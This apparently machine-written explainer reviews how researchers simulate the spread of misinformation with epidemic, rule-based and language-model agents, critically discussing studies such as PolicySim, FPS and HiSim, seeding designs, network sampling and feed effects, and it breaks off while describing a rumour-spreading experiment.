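# Simulating the spread of misinformation with language-model agents: seeding, measurement and tests of intervention policies

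## What a simulated misinformation experiment is and where it came from

A simulated misinformation experiment is a computer model of a social network in which researchers release a false or misleading post, let artificial users react to it over several rounds, and count how many come to believe it or pass it on. They then repeat the run with a policy in place, such as a fact-check or a limit on whose posts others see, and compare the counts. "Misinformation" covers false or misleading content whether or not the person sharing it means to deceive. In older models, the artificial users follow fixed formulas. Since about 2022, many have been language-model agents. Researchers give a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, a description of a person and the posts that person sees, and the model writes or chooses a reaction.

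In a recent example, *PolicySim* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) modelled a network on real Twitter users and had 20% of the simulated users start by posting a message about gun registration and President Obama, which the experimenters treated as misinformation. With no policy, 40% of users ended up misinformed. The share was 24% when an algorithm learned to adjust how likely each user's posts were to reach others. The run with no policy is the baseline run, which is needed to judge the policy's effect because a dull post might have misinformed only 24% of users without any policy.

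The network in such a model consists of nodes, one for each user, and links between them. In *PolicySim*, a link runs from a follower to the account that user follows, and links form and disappear as users follow and unfollow each other. Two features of real networks matter a good deal for how posts spread. First, most users have few links while a handful, called hubs, have a great many. Networks with this pattern are called scale-free, and *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) describes the pattern as nearly universal on social media. Second, users tend to link with people like themselves, a tendency called homophily. A post that reaches a hub can reach many users in one round, whereas a post that starts among like-minded users may spread through their cluster and get no further.

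The persona is the description that a language model acts from. It typically gives the user's age or occupation, views, interests and manner of posting.

### Why researchers simulate

A platform can measure how a new feed affects its users with an A/B test, in which some users get the new feed, others keep the old one, and the company compares the two groups. Huang and colleagues object that such a test reveals harm only after deployment, when feedback may come late and some damage may be irreversible. Park, Morris and colleagues (2022), in *Social Simulacra*, add that the method suits only a few large platforms, mostly for small changes after launch, and that users may not know they are in a test. The community designers in their study were used to writing rules against problems only after those problems had damaged a community.

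In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) report that platforms increasingly restrict both collaboration with outside researchers and access to their data. Academics can still build a browser extension that rearranges volunteers' feeds, but this costs money and requires users' consent. They can also build a mock platform, but it is hard to give it the variety of a real feed. Survey experiments are easier, but it is uncertain how far their results carry over to real platforms. Li and colleagues use simulation to narrow a list of candidate policies before testing them in trials with people, and they say that simulation cannot replace those trials.

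Some questions would require a model even if access were unrestricted. An experiment on individuals can show that a warning makes a person slightly less likely to believe a false story, but not what happens across a network when everyone who disbelieves the story also doesn't pass it on. Nobody can run the same week of Twitter twice, once with the policy and once without. Epidemiologists have a similar problem because they can't deliberately experiment with live epidemics. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (Pastor-Satorras, Castellano and colleagues, 2014) points out that models have therefore been their main means of testing theories and interventions. Researchers who study rumours borrowed those models.

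### Rumours as epidemics

The standard epidemic model sorts a population into three groups. Susceptible people have not caught the infection, infected people have it and can pass it on, and recovered people no longer can. For a rumour, a recovered user is one who recognises it and deletes it, ignores it or stops passing it on, according to the survey *Schemes of Propagation Models and Source Estimators for Rumor Source Detection* (2021).

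In each round, every susceptible person becomes infected with probability β × I/N, and every infected person recovers with probability γ. Here I is the number of infected people, N is the population size, β is the transmission rate and γ is the recovery rate. In the basic model, both rates stay fixed for the whole run.

Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 users are sharing a false post, with β at 0.5 and γ at 0.25. In the first round, about 5 of the 990 susceptible users start sharing it (990 × 0.5 × 10/1,000) and 2 or 3 of the original sharers stop, so the number of sharers grows. Whether it grows depends on the ratio β/γ, which is the number of new sharers that one sharer produces before stopping, as long as nearly everyone is still susceptible. The post dies out if this ratio is below 1. Here the ratio is 2, and the post stops spreading after about 80% of users have shared it.

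*Integrating Persuasion Theory into the Epidemiological Modelling of Health Misinformation Spread* (2026) criticises the model for predicting near-universal exposure whenever the ratio exceeds 1, when real misinformation often spreads slowly and incompletely. The criticism is a little overstated for ratios just above 1, since at 1.2 the post in the example would reach only about a third of users. But at 3 it would reach about 94%, and the basic model cannot represent a popular rumour that stalls halfway.

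The basic model also assumes that anyone can infect anyone. *Opinion Dynamics* (2025) describes the usual fix, which is to place people on a network and let them infect only their neighbours.

People may not drop a rumour the way they get over an illness. Daley and Kendall (1964), in *Epidemics and Rumours*, warned that even the broad results of a rumour model need not match what the analogy with disease suggests. Their model has ignorants (who have not heard the rumour), spreaders (who tell it) and stiflers (who know it and keep quiet). A spreader does not become a stifler through the passage of time alone, but by meeting someone who already knows the rumour, because it is then stale news.

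Nekovee, Moreno and colleagues (2008), in *Theory of rumour spreading in complex social networks*, worked out what follows from this. Let λ be the rate at which an ignorant who meets a spreader takes up the rumour, α the rate at which a spreader gives up after meeting someone who knows it, δ the rate at which spreaders simply forget or lose interest, and k the number of contacts per person. If everyone has roughly the same number of contacts, the fraction R of people who ever hear the rumour satisfies

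R = 1 − e^(−εR), where ε = (α + λ)k / (δ + αk).

The rumour spreads widely only if ε is greater than 1. Without forgetting (δ = 0), ε equals 1 + λ/α, which is always greater than 1, so every rumour takes off however unpersuasive it is. This happens because hardly anyone knows the rumour at the start, so the first spreaders meet nobody who could silence them. With forgetting, there is a threshold again, the same one as in the epidemic model. Whether a weak rumour can die out therefore depends on what the modeller assumes about why people stop talking. The shape of the network matters as well. Nekovee and colleagues found that on scale-free networks the threshold shrinks towards zero as the network grows, and that rumours spread much faster at first than on networks with randomly placed links.

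### Users with rules of their own

Epidemic equations treat everyone in a group alike, or at best distinguish people by their number of links. An agent-based model gives each individual a state and a set of rules, and the overall pattern emerges from the individuals' behaviour. Larooij and Törnberg trace the method in social science to Thomas Schelling's work on segregation in the early 1970s. In Schelling's model, agents from two groups live on a grid, and each agent moves to an empty cell if too few of its neighbours belong to its own group. Even a modest preference of this kind can produce a sharply divided grid, although no rule specifies that outcome.

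Gausen, Luk and Guo (2021), in *Can We Stop Fake News?*, applied the method to stories about COVID-19 on Twitter. Their model has 10,000 agents. Susceptible agents have no view of the story yet. Believers accept it and try to convince others, while deniers reject it and try to convince others that it is false. Cured agents used to believe it and now keep silent. The false story starts with 4% of agents as believers, and each round then runs as follows:

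1. Believers try to convert their susceptible neighbours and succeed with a fixed probability. A neighbour may become a denier instead, with another fixed probability.
2. Deniers try to win over susceptible neighbours, again with a fixed probability.
3. Deniers try to cure neighbours who believe the story.

Some agents are influential, and their attempts succeed more often.

Gausen and colleagues set the probabilities by running the model, measuring how far its curve was from the real Twitter activity around a story, then adjusting the probabilities and running it again. They did this for one false story, that China had stolen the coronavirus from Canada and turned it into a bioweapon, and one true story, an explainer headed "What is COVID-19?". For the false story, the best fit gave a believer a 1% chance per round of converting a susceptible neighbour.

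They then tried three countermeasures one at a time. Under blocking, an agent disappears from circulation after three complaints, and a denier complains about a sharer with 10% probability. Inoculation warns users about misinformation in advance and so lowers the chance of conversion. Accuracy flags prompt users to think about whether a post is accurate, which the model represents as a higher chance that deniers win over their neighbours. The strength of the last two came from experiments with people, which had found a 6.5% drop in the likelihood of believing misinformation after a warning and a 4.8% gain in the quality of shared posts after a prompt. (The 6.5% is presumably a proportional cut. Taking 6.5 percentage points off a 1% chance would leave a negative probability.)

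The table gives the change in the share of agents spreading each story, relative to the baseline and averaged over ten runs.

| Countermeasure | False story, average over the run | False story, peak | True story, average over the run | True story, peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoculation | −36% | −8% | −12% | −2% |
| Accuracy flags | −26% | −2% | −5% | +18% |
| Blocking | −33% | +11% | −25% | −12% |

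These are relative changes, so a fall of 36% would take an average of 10% of agents down to 6.4%. The drop from 40% to 24% in *PolicySim* is a relative fall of 40%.

Gausen and colleagues concluded that inoculation and accuracy flags strike the best balance, because blocking reduces the spread of the true story nearly as much as that of the false one. The averages support that ranking, but the peaks are harder to interpret. Blocking raised the peak of the false story and accuracy flags raised the peak of the true one, although nothing obvious in the model's rules explains either increase. The percentages come from ten runs and are reported without a margin of error, so chance is a plausible explanation. Gausen and colleagues recommend such models for comparing policies and warn against treating the output as an exact prediction.

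A more basic problem is that the model doesn't represent whether a story is true. The two stories differ only in their starting numbers, the length of the run and the fitted probabilities. Accuracy flags are prompts meant to sharpen users' judgement, and Gausen and colleagues applied the same formula for them to both stories. In the run with the true story, the deniers are wrong to reject it, so the flags help the people who are mistaken. The damage was small in this case, at 5%, but the model could not have represented the flags working as intended on a true story, because the stories have no content for its agents to read.

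### From fixed rules to language models

Fixed rules generally leave out the text of the post and the reader's reasons for reacting to it. If a researcher rewords the false claim, or attaches a rude correction instead of a polite one, a rule-based agent behaves the same unless someone changes a probability by hand. Larooij and Törnberg note that such models seldom account for beliefs, memories or past dealings between people, and that modellers often chose the rules because they seemed sensible. A language-model agent processes the wording, but it may not react as a person would.

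In 2022 Park and colleagues used GPT-3, an early large language model, to expand about ten sample personas into a thousand and had them post and reply in a mock Reddit community. A designer could add a rule or a moderator's comment and see how the conversation changed. People shown a real and a generated conversation side by side mistook the generated one for the real one 41% of the time. In 2023 another team led by Park placed agents with memories and plans in a small artificial town, and Larooij and Törnberg date the field's rapid growth from that paper. The same year Törnberg and colleagues used language-model users to compare feed algorithms. In 2024 Liu and colleagues simulated the spread of fake news. *Ahead of the Spread* (2026) describes their simulation as one in which agents with distinct personalities and short- and long-term memory exchange opinions day by day and drift from scepticism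 towards acceptance, while the researchers test interventions. Also in 2024, OASIS, a simulator of X and Reddit, increased the number of agents to one million.

Language-model agents have several drawbacks, and the first is that they are slow. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues, 2026) took Schelling's segregation model, with roughly 320 agents on a grid, and had a small language model count the neighbours for one of them. Twenty runs of the original took about 2 seconds. With the one altered agent they took 8,917 seconds, or nearly two and a half hours, and the results were statistically indistinguishable. The task was too simple for a language model to improve on, so the comparison measures only the slowdown, not any benefit. Slow runs also limit how much evidence a study can gather. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 studies with language-model agents in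 2025 and found that most relied on a single run, and that none had carried out the checks needed to learn which settings drive the result. By contrast, Gausen and colleagues' simulation was fast enough for ten runs of 10,000 agents for every policy.

Anyone can also look up why an agent in a rule-based model such as Gausen's changed its mind, and anyone with the code and the same random numbers can reproduce the change, whereas a language model's answer comes from billions of parameters and may differ the next time. The older models are therefore still used for comparison. *SocioVerse2* (2026) builds classic models such as Schelling's twice, once with the original rule and once with a language model making the decision from the same information, to see whether the familiar pattern still appears. It also tests mixed populations on a Twitter-like network, in which language models control the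 core users and fixed rules control everyone else.

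## How a simulated user decides whether to pass a post on

In Gausen and colleagues' model, a believer converted a neighbour with a fixed probability. Simulations with language-model agents replace that probability with the language model's answer to a question. In the simplest design, the question is whether the agent would share the story.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model-driven Multi-Agent Simulation for News Diffusion Under Different Network Structures*, gave each of about 300 agents an age, a gender and a high or low level of each of the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The day after an agent receives a story, the simulation prompts GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, with the agent's persona and the story. The model generates an opinion of the story, then a yes or no answer, with reasons,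 on whether the agent would like to share it with friends "based on your personality". If the answer is yes, all the agent's neighbours receive the story and go through the same process a day later. The agents have no memory and share a story at most once, so this design requires the least computation of those covered here.

One agent was given the persona of a 47-year-old woman with high extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness. It was shown a story that the congressman Paul Gosar had asked police to arrest illegal immigrants attending the State of the Union address. The agent called the request potentially harmful but shared the story, citing a duty to inform friends. Another agent shared the same story while asking friends whether it was accurate. A count of shares therefore includes some that question the story, although Li, Zhang and colleagues assume that any agent that forwarded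 it was at least somewhat influenced.

They also set one trait at a time to high or low for every agent. Extraversion and openness affected sharing most, which agrees with surveys of real people. But the prompt defined high extraversion as "sociable" and low openness as "closed-minded", and instructed the model to decide by personality. A model could produce much of this pattern just by following those instructions, so the agreement with surveys is weak evidence that the agents behave like people.

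### Memory and changes of mind

An agent that answers one question can't change its mind. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *From Skepticism to Acceptance*, built an early simulation in which agents can. Their Fake news Propagation Simulation, or FPS, follows belief in a story, and it also runs on GPT-3.5. Each agent has a name, an age between 18 and 64, an education level, a random set of Big Five traits and an initial attitude to the story. The run begins with one believer, and each agent's day goes as follows:

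1. The program picks several other agents at random, and the agent hears their opinions.
2. The model summarises those opinions, including whether the others believe the story. This summary is the agent's short-term memory.
3. The model merges the summary into a long-term memory, which condenses all the earlier days. The program then clears the short-term memory.
4. In the reflection step, the model receives the persona, the agent's previous opinion and the long-term memory. It writes a tweet with the updated opinion, marks belief as 1 or disbelief as 0, and gives its reasons.

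FPS borrows the three groups of the epidemic model, except that an agent who has stopped believing the story can relapse.

Liu and colleagues report rates from a simulation of 30 agents over 15 days. By the end, all 30 agents believed a false political story, and 13 believed a false science story. They note that false political news also spreads fastest on the real Twitter, and that agents find false science news easier to identify. The second point suggests a less encouraging explanation for the difference, which is that GPT-3.5 may have had enough scientific knowledge to reject the claim, whatever persona it was given.

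Personality also affected whether agents believed the story. When every agent was highly agreeable and neurotic, 26 of the 30 ended up believing it, compared with 14 when every agent was low on both traits. Michael, one of the agreeable agents, changed his mind repeatedly for much of the run. He came to believe the story on the sixth day because his memory recorded that the others "all believe". Sandra, whose persona included the word "distrust", hardly ever changed her mind. As with the yes-or-no agents, the persona more or less amounted to an instruction.

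Liu and colleagues then added an official spokesperson who refutes the political story to every agent. A refutation on the first day reduced early belief, but some agents later relapsed. A refutation on the seventh day produced a steadier decline, though from a much higher level. Daily refutations did no better than refutations every three days. They conclude that early and repeated refutation works best, but the effect on the final number of believers was small. With no refutation, all 30 agents believed the story, compared with 28 after a single refutation and 27 after several. About half of the agents who believed the story never stopped believing it.

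The study also removed parts of the agent to see what each contributed. Without long-term memory, one day's conversations were not enough to change agents' opinions. Without short-term memory, the variety of opinions fell by a quarter. Removing the reasoning affected the results least, although the agents' tweets then mostly repeated what they had heard.

Liu and colleagues treat the good fit between their curves and an epidemic equation as verification of the simulation, but this verification is weak because the comparison is between two models and uses no data from real users.

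Memory also increases the number of model calls a simulation needs. FPS makes about three calls per agent per day, or 1,350 for 30 agents over 15 days. A thousand agents would need 45,000 over the same period. An FPS agent never decides whether to pass the story on, because every agent it meets hears its opinion.

### One round on a simulated platform

Later designs give the agent a feed and a set of actions to choose from. In their 2026 study of platform policies, Li, Wertz and colleagues use a prompt that gives the model a name, age, gender and education, shows it a list of posts, and asks it to behave as it naturally would on Twitter. The model then calls functions to like, comment on or repost a post, or to follow its author.

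*PolicySim* adds a memory and a record of each user's stance. Suppose one of its users sees the false post about gun registration.

The user's persona comes from a real account. Huang and colleagues had a language model read up to 20 of the account's past posts, along with details such as its follower count, and write a profile. The profile covers the user's likely identity, interests, posting style and interaction habits, such as how often they retweet.

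The program next retrieves memories related to the post. It stores each memory with the round in which it formed and an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. The chance of recalling a memory is proportional to

e^(−λΔt) × similarity,

where Δt is the memory's age in rounds, λ sets how fast memories fade, and the similarity is between the embeddings of the memory and the new post. Huang and colleagues set λ to 1. A memory from the previous round with a similarity of 0.5 then has a weight of 0.18, while one from three rounds ago with a similarity of 0.9 has a weight of 0.04. So the program is about four times as likely to recall the less relevant memory, because it is fresher. After five rounds, a memory keeps less than 1% of its original weight. If the user read a correction that long ago, it will probably not come to mind unless there is little else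 to recall.

The prompt contains the profile, the topic, the latest news, the memories and the post, and states whether the user follows the sender. The model can choose several actions at once, for example retweeting the post with a comment and following its author. It can also reply, like, dislike, unfollow or do nothing. Afterwards the model summarizes the parts of the post that matter most to this user, and the program stores the summary as a new memory.

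Finally, a language model reads the user's profile and actions so far and classifies the user's stance as −1 (against), 0 (neutral) or 1 (for). Because such classifications can be wrong, the program blends each new one with the previous score:

s(t) = a × s(t−1) + (1 − a) × new score, with a = 0.8.

If the model misclassifies a user with a score of 1 as an opponent for one round, the score falls to 0.6 (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × −1) instead of −1, and rises to 0.68 a round later. But the score also lags behind real changes. An opponent at −1 who switches sides permanently moves to −0.6, −0.28 and −0.02 over the next three rounds and only turns positive, at 0.18, in the fourth, which is a long delay in a run of ten rounds.

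### Training the agent instead of instructing it

All the agents described so far could run on a prompt alone. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) argues that prompted agents tend to fall back on stereotypes, drift over long runs and react to the phrasing of the prompt. Huang and colleagues instead trained a model on what real users did, in two stages. They started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model with 3 billion parameters.

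The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. Each training example pairs a topic and a user's profile with the action the real user took and the text they wrote. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make that response more probable, word by word.

The second stage, direct preference optimisation, teaches by contrast. For each example, the untrained model generates alternative responses, and the researchers keep three that differ from the real one in meaning or in the chosen action. Training then lowers the following loss:

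loss = −log σ( β × [ log(p(real)/p₀(real)) − log(p(rejected)/p₀(rejected)) ] )

Here p is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, and p₀ is the probability that the fine-tuned model from the first stage gives to it. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, set to 0.1, controls how strongly the contrast counts. At the start of training p equals p₀, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If the model doubles the probability of the real response and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.63.

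Huang and colleagues measured how often each version of the agent chose the action that the real user had taken, such as posting or retweeting, and averaged the results over five runs.

| Version of the agent | Correct actions | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 36.1% | 25.3 |
| Untrained, 3 billion parameters | 60.6% | 26.9 |
| Untrained, 7 billion parameters | 50.6% | 25.6 |
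| Fine-tuning only | 54.4% | 22.9 |
| Preference optimisation only | 53.9% | 24.4 |
| Both stages, no profile | 58.3% | 30.0 |
| Both stages, with profile | 65.6% | 19.7 |

The full agent scored highest, but it beat the untrained model by only 5 points, and the standard deviation is about 20. Other differences in the table also look like noise, such as the larger untrained model doing worse than the smaller one and each training stage seeming to do harm on its own. Huang and colleagues' explanation for the harm is that preference optimisation needs fine-tuning as a foundation. They may be right, but these results aren't enough to establish it. Training had a clearer effect on the writing, whose similarity to real users' posts rose from 48 to 58 out of 100.

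The agent gets a third of its actions wrong, but this figure doesn't show whether the mistakes are biased towards sharing too much or too little. Without such a bias, many of the mistakes will cancel out in a count over a thousand users, but a consistent bias can change the outcome. In the epidemic model, a post dies out when each sharer produces 0.9 new sharers on average. Agents that share 20% too readily would raise that to 1.08, and the post would spread.

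Other work on training has had mixed results. *BluePrint* (2025) groups similar social media users and trains models to predict a group member's next action or message. Its 7-billion-parameter models sometimes produced gibberish or responses that the program couldn't parse, so the researchers generated three candidates each time and had another model pick the most human-like. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026) trained several models on the same data and tested them on SimBench, a benchmark of how well models reproduce human responses. Scores rose on average, but those of an already strong model barely changed or fell slightly.

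Training a model to decide whether to pass a post on also requires examples of users seeing a post and ignoring it, which public data rarely include. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) gives a model up to 29 of a user's earlier exchanges and has it write the user's next reply. This models users only as people who reply, so it can test what they would say but not whether they would reply at all. That is a serious gap for simulating misinformation, because a post's reach depends largely on how many people scroll past it.

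*AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* points out that trained agents inherit the biases of their data and may generalise poorly to new conditions. This is a further difficulty for policy experiments, because a simulated policy is usually a new condition. If the training data come from a platform without warning labels, they contain no examples of how its users react to such labels.

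Huang and colleagues found that training an agent on Twitter data also raised its "suitability" score on Weibo, a Chinese platform, from 52 to 70 out of 100. But a language model awarded those scores, so they don't show that the agent predicts what Weibo users do.

### Language models for the few, formulas for the rest

Most content on a social network comes from a small minority of users. *Unveiling the Truth and Facilitating Change* (Mou, Wei and Huang, 2024) therefore saves money by using a language model only for the most influential or active users. Its simulator, HiSim, has 1,000 users for each event it models, all based on real Twitter accounts from movements such as #MeToo. GPT-3.5 plays 300 core users, whom the researchers picked for being widely retweeted or very active. For each of the other 700, the ordinary users, a formula updates a single number between −1 and 1 that represents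 the user's attitude.

HiSim can use any of five formulas. One of the simplest is the bounded confidence model, in which people listen only to views fairly close to their own. If user i hears user j, then i's attitude changes by

α × (attitude of j − attitude of i), provided that the two differ by less than ε.

For #MeToo, the best fit was α = 0.1 and ε = 0.3. A user at 0.2 therefore moves to 0.22 after hearing someone at 0.4, but ignores someone at 0.6. When a core user writes a post, a language model and a sentiment tool convert it into a number for the formula.

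An event of 14 rounds cost $20 to $30 at the prices of the time, and adding ordinary users costs almost nothing. Repeated runs were still too expensive for Mou and colleagues, so they generated the core users' posts once and reran only the formulas around them. Their averages therefore leave out any variation in what the language model might have written. *SocioVerse2* kept the same split of 300 and 700 users in 2026.

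The hybrid usually followed the real movement of average opinion better than formulas alone, but it was much less successful at predicting what individual core users would do. HiSim's agents chose correctly between posting and retweeting in 73% of cases for #MeToo, 67% for the overturning of Roe v. Wade and 78% for Black Lives Matter. Retweets made up 81%, 94% and 91% of the three test sets, so always answering "retweet" would have been more accurate on each. Mou and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the agents distinguish well between users who write their own posts and users who prefer to retweet.

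Some agents also retweeted a news item that was not a tweet, or retweeted themselves round after round. Mou and colleagues attribute the self-retweeting to a lack of other material, because some agents followed nobody else in the sample.

The hybrid has two limits for research on misinformation. Ordinary users respond to a number, so rewording the false post or its correction affects them only if the number changes. And in HiSim ordinary users don't influence core users, so a rumour that starts among small accounts can't reach a celebrity through them.

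### Whether the stated reasons explain the action

Researchers value language-model agents partly because they can ask the agents for reasons. Li, Zhang and colleagues call this a key advantage over older models, and they noticed from the agents' reasons that some share a story to start a discussion. HiSim's prompt requires a "thought" before every action. One agent with an activist's profile explained that a post matched its progressive values, then retweeted it.

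A language model writes its answer from beginning to end, so reasons written after a decision can't have influenced it. The FPS prompt asks for the tweet, then the 0 or 1, then the reasoning. This may help explain why removing the reasoning changed so little.

Even when an agent gives its reasons before it acts, those reasons may not determine what it does. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) compared what role-playing models said they believed with what they did in the Trust Game, in which one player decides how much money to entrust to another, and found systematic inconsistencies. Reminding a model of its own stated belief helped with some models, while imposing a belief tended to make consistency worse. The study suggests that newer models, which reason at length before they answer, might do better. If the same gap occurred in a misinformation experiment, an agent's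 reported belief in a story would be a poor guide to whether it shares the story.

*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of inconsistency. An agent may act against its stated decision, or its decision may not follow from its own reasoning. The study uses poker because the strength of a hand and the size of the bets give a reasonable standard for judging a move. There is no such standard for deciding whether to share a post, so faulty reasoning is much harder to detect.

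A simulation could match real users' behaviour perfectly and still be wrong about their reasons. *What People Almost Did* (2026) gives the example of two teenagers who behave identically on social media, only one of them out of fear of being judged. A change to the platform's design might help that teenager and do nothing for the other. Similarly, one user might share a false story because she believes it, and another to ask whether it is true. A fact-check could stop the first from sharing it and answer the second's question. A simulation that has their reasons wrong will misjudge the fact-checking policy even if it predicted both shares.

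## Placing the false post: seeds, networks and feeds

Before the first round, researchers decide which users start with the false post, who follows whom, and how the simulated platform picks what each user sees. These choices determine part of the result before any agent reads a post. For example, a user who follows nobody will see the false post only if the feed includes it.

### Who starts with the post

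The simplest seed is a single user. Li, Zhang and colleagues gave the story to the best-connected of their roughly 300 agents and ran the simulation for seven days. This design can show how far a story travels from one prominent account, but the run ends at once if that agent declines to share it.

*PolicySim* seeds 20% of users with the false claim, so the claim is common from the start. The run can test whether a policy contains the claim, but not whether it would have become common by itself. Researchers can also mix false items into a stream of true news, as Liu, Le and colleagues did in *MOSAIC* (2025) with one false item in ten, to see whether a policy reduces engagement with false news more than with true news.

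Finally, the seed can be a group of automated accounts that keep posting throughout the run. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, used ten such accounts among 50 agents to study what coordination adds to a campaign.

| Seeding design | Starting point | Question it can answer | What the spread figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One well-connected source (Li, Zhang and colleagues) | 1 of about 300 users | How far can a story travel from one account? | Users who received or forwarded the story |
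| Many users with the same claim (Huang and colleagues) | 20% of users | Can a policy contain a claim already in circulation? | Misinformed users |
| False items among true ones (*MOSAIC*) | 10% of news items | Does a policy affect false news more than true news? | Likes, shares and comments on each kind |
| Accounts that keep posting (Orlando and colleagues) | 10 of 50 users | What does coordination add? | Re-shares per post, cascade size, use of a hashtag |

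The figures in the last column count different things, but even if they all counted misinformed users, they would not be comparable. Suppose that two runs both end with 40% of users misinformed. If one started with a single source in a network of 300, the number of misinformed users has grown from 1 to 120. If the other started with 20% of users believing the post, and they all still do, the number has only doubled. Counting seeded users can also make a policy's effect look smaller. If *PolicySim*'s seeded users count as misinformed throughout, its drop from 40% to 24% means that the policy cut newly misinformed users from 20% of the network to 4%. That is a relative fall of 80%, compared with 40% when seeded users are included.

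A post's spread doesn't grow in proportion to the number of users seeded with it, so subtracting those users from the total doesn't correct for the size of the seed. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) ran 1,000 agents on a small open model. They told each agent how many of the accounts it followed supported a post, and asked whether it would reshare it. For each post, they looked for the tipping point, the share of users who had to start with the post for it to reach half the network. This was between about 6% and 15% on scale-free networks, depending on the post, and between about 6% and 21% on randomly linked networks with an average of five connections per user. A post spread little below its tipping point but jumped to most of the network above it.

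A run that seeds 20% of users therefore starts close to or above the tipping point of every post on those networks, while a run with one source in 300 starts far below it. This matters for policies, because a small change in users' behaviour has a much larger effect near the tipping point. Baumann and Starnini express the amplification as

χ = 1 + G′ + G′² + … = 1 / (1 − G′),

where G′ is the average number of further links that start carrying the post when one extra link does. If G′ is 0.5, the network doubles a small change. If it is 0.95, the network multiplies the change by 20. The same warning label could look powerful in one study and nearly useless in another just because the researchers chose different seeds.

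The four posts were political opinions, such as "Migration must be stopped", and the prompt described the agent as a user trying to maximise engagement. The tipping points for false stories may be quite different.

It also matters which users hold the post. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) used a game in which pairs of agents try to choose the same one of two words. They let 10,000 agents settle on one word, then replaced some with agents that always chose the other. On the network with the most pronounced hubs, the median share needed to overturn the first word was 3% when the stubborn agents sat at the hubs, 16% when they sat at random positions and 35% when they had few connections. A seed of 20% would therefore have been far more than enough at the hubs but too little among agents with few connections. Agreeing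 on a word is not the same as believing a false story, however, and real believers, unlike these stubborn agents, sometimes give up.

### Generated and sampled networks

Most researchers generate their networks. In a random network, every possible link exists with the same probability. A common way to build a scale-free network is to add users one at a time, with each new user more likely to link to accounts that already have many connections, which produces hubs. It is easy to generate many networks of the same kind. Baumann and Starnini made 500 of each kind, so a result doesn't depend on one unusual arrangement.

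The number of connections also affects whether language-model agents share a post. In Baumann and Starnini's study, agents that saw 2 of their 10 contacts support a post shared it at most 1% of the time. When agents saw the same proportion of support from 100 contacts, they shared it between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. Baumann and Starnini cite research that found the opposite tendency on Twitter, where highly connected users are less likely to share any given message because more messages compete for their attention. If that research is right, simulated hubs may share posts too often.

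The alternative is to sample a real network, but a sample leaves out most of the people its users follow. Huang and colleagues started from TwiBot-20, a research collection of 229,000 Twitter users and 456,000 follow links. They selected human users associated with politics who had both tweets and neighbours, which left 924 users and 302 links.

Each link has two ends, so the average user has 2 × 302 / 924 = 0.65 links. The 302 links can connect at most 604 users, which leaves at least 320 with none. Each link can reduce the number of separate groups by at most one, so the network has at least 924 − 302 = 622 groups, counting each unconnected user as a group. If the links were placed at random, the average user would belong to a group of about three. By contrast, the example profile that Huang and colleagues print belongs to a user who follows 1,182 accounts and has 8,856 followers.

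On this graph, a post that spreads only along follow links soon stops spreading. The seed of 20% is about 185 users. If they are placed at random, about 16% of the links (0.8 × 0.2), or 48 links, run from a user without the post to one who has it. At most about 48 more users would therefore see the post from an account they follow. Onward sharing would add few others, because users have on average only a third of a follower each.

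Yet 40% of users, or about 370, ended up misinformed in the baseline run. Even if 185 of them are the original posters, follow links can explain only a minority of the rest. Users may follow new accounts during the run, but only after the recommender shows them a stranger's post. *PolicySim*'s 40% is therefore largely a result of its recommender, and provides little evidence about how a claim spreads among people who follow one another.

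### What the feed adds

*PolicySim*'s feed has three channels. The follow channel shows a post to the author's followers one round after it appears. Personalised recommendation picks posts whose meaning resembles the user's profile and past behaviour, regardless of who wrote them. The headline channel shows everyone the same trending topics and major news. A false post in the headline channel can therefore reach the whole network in one round, even if the network has few links. Personalised recommendation can spread it between isolated users with similar interests.

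Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MIDSim*, tested how much each kind of channel matters by turning channels off. They simulated how news of a reviewer leak at an AI conference spread on Weibo, RedNote (another Chinese platform) and Twitter. Agents could see the news through social channels (posts by accounts they follow and notifications) or algorithmic ones (recommendation and search). The simulated amount of sharing was closest to the real amount when all the channels were on. When only one kind was on, social channels gave the closer match on Weibo, and algorithmic channels did on RedNote and Twitter.

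The Twitter result is somewhat doubtful because Liu, Cao and colleagues set the probability that governs the follow feed to 0.055, whereas the feed worked at full strength for Weibo and RedNote. If they kept that setting when they switched off the algorithmic channels, the social channels were unlikely to do well. The Weibo data are also thin, with 130 users and 114 shares. Still, the study gives reason to doubt simulations that have only follow links, such as the one by Li, Zhang and colleagues. It also found that recommendations based on interests matched the real events better than popular or random ones.

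Another way to isolate the feed's effect is to disable the language model. *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (2026) does this and changes the recommender on a fixed scale-free network of 1,000 agents, so differences between runs can't come from what a model happened to write.

### Four rumours on four networks

In *Simulating Rumor Spreading in Social Networks using LLM Agents*, Hu, Liakopoulos and colleagues (2025) varied the network, the seed and the personas in a single set-up. Their agents run on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Each has a name, age, job and character traits, such as Leo, a 35-year-old software developer who is "Analytical, Persistent". Each also has two scores, one from 1 to 4 for accepting rumours and one from 1 to 3 for forwarding them. At the lowest acceptance score, an agent needs confirmation before it believes anything new. At the highest,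 it believes rumours easily even if others have criticised them.

The four rumours were that the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu is not dead, that a living dinosaur has turned up in Yellowstone National Park, that real people operate large language models, and that three ales a day can heal cancer. A run has 500 steps:

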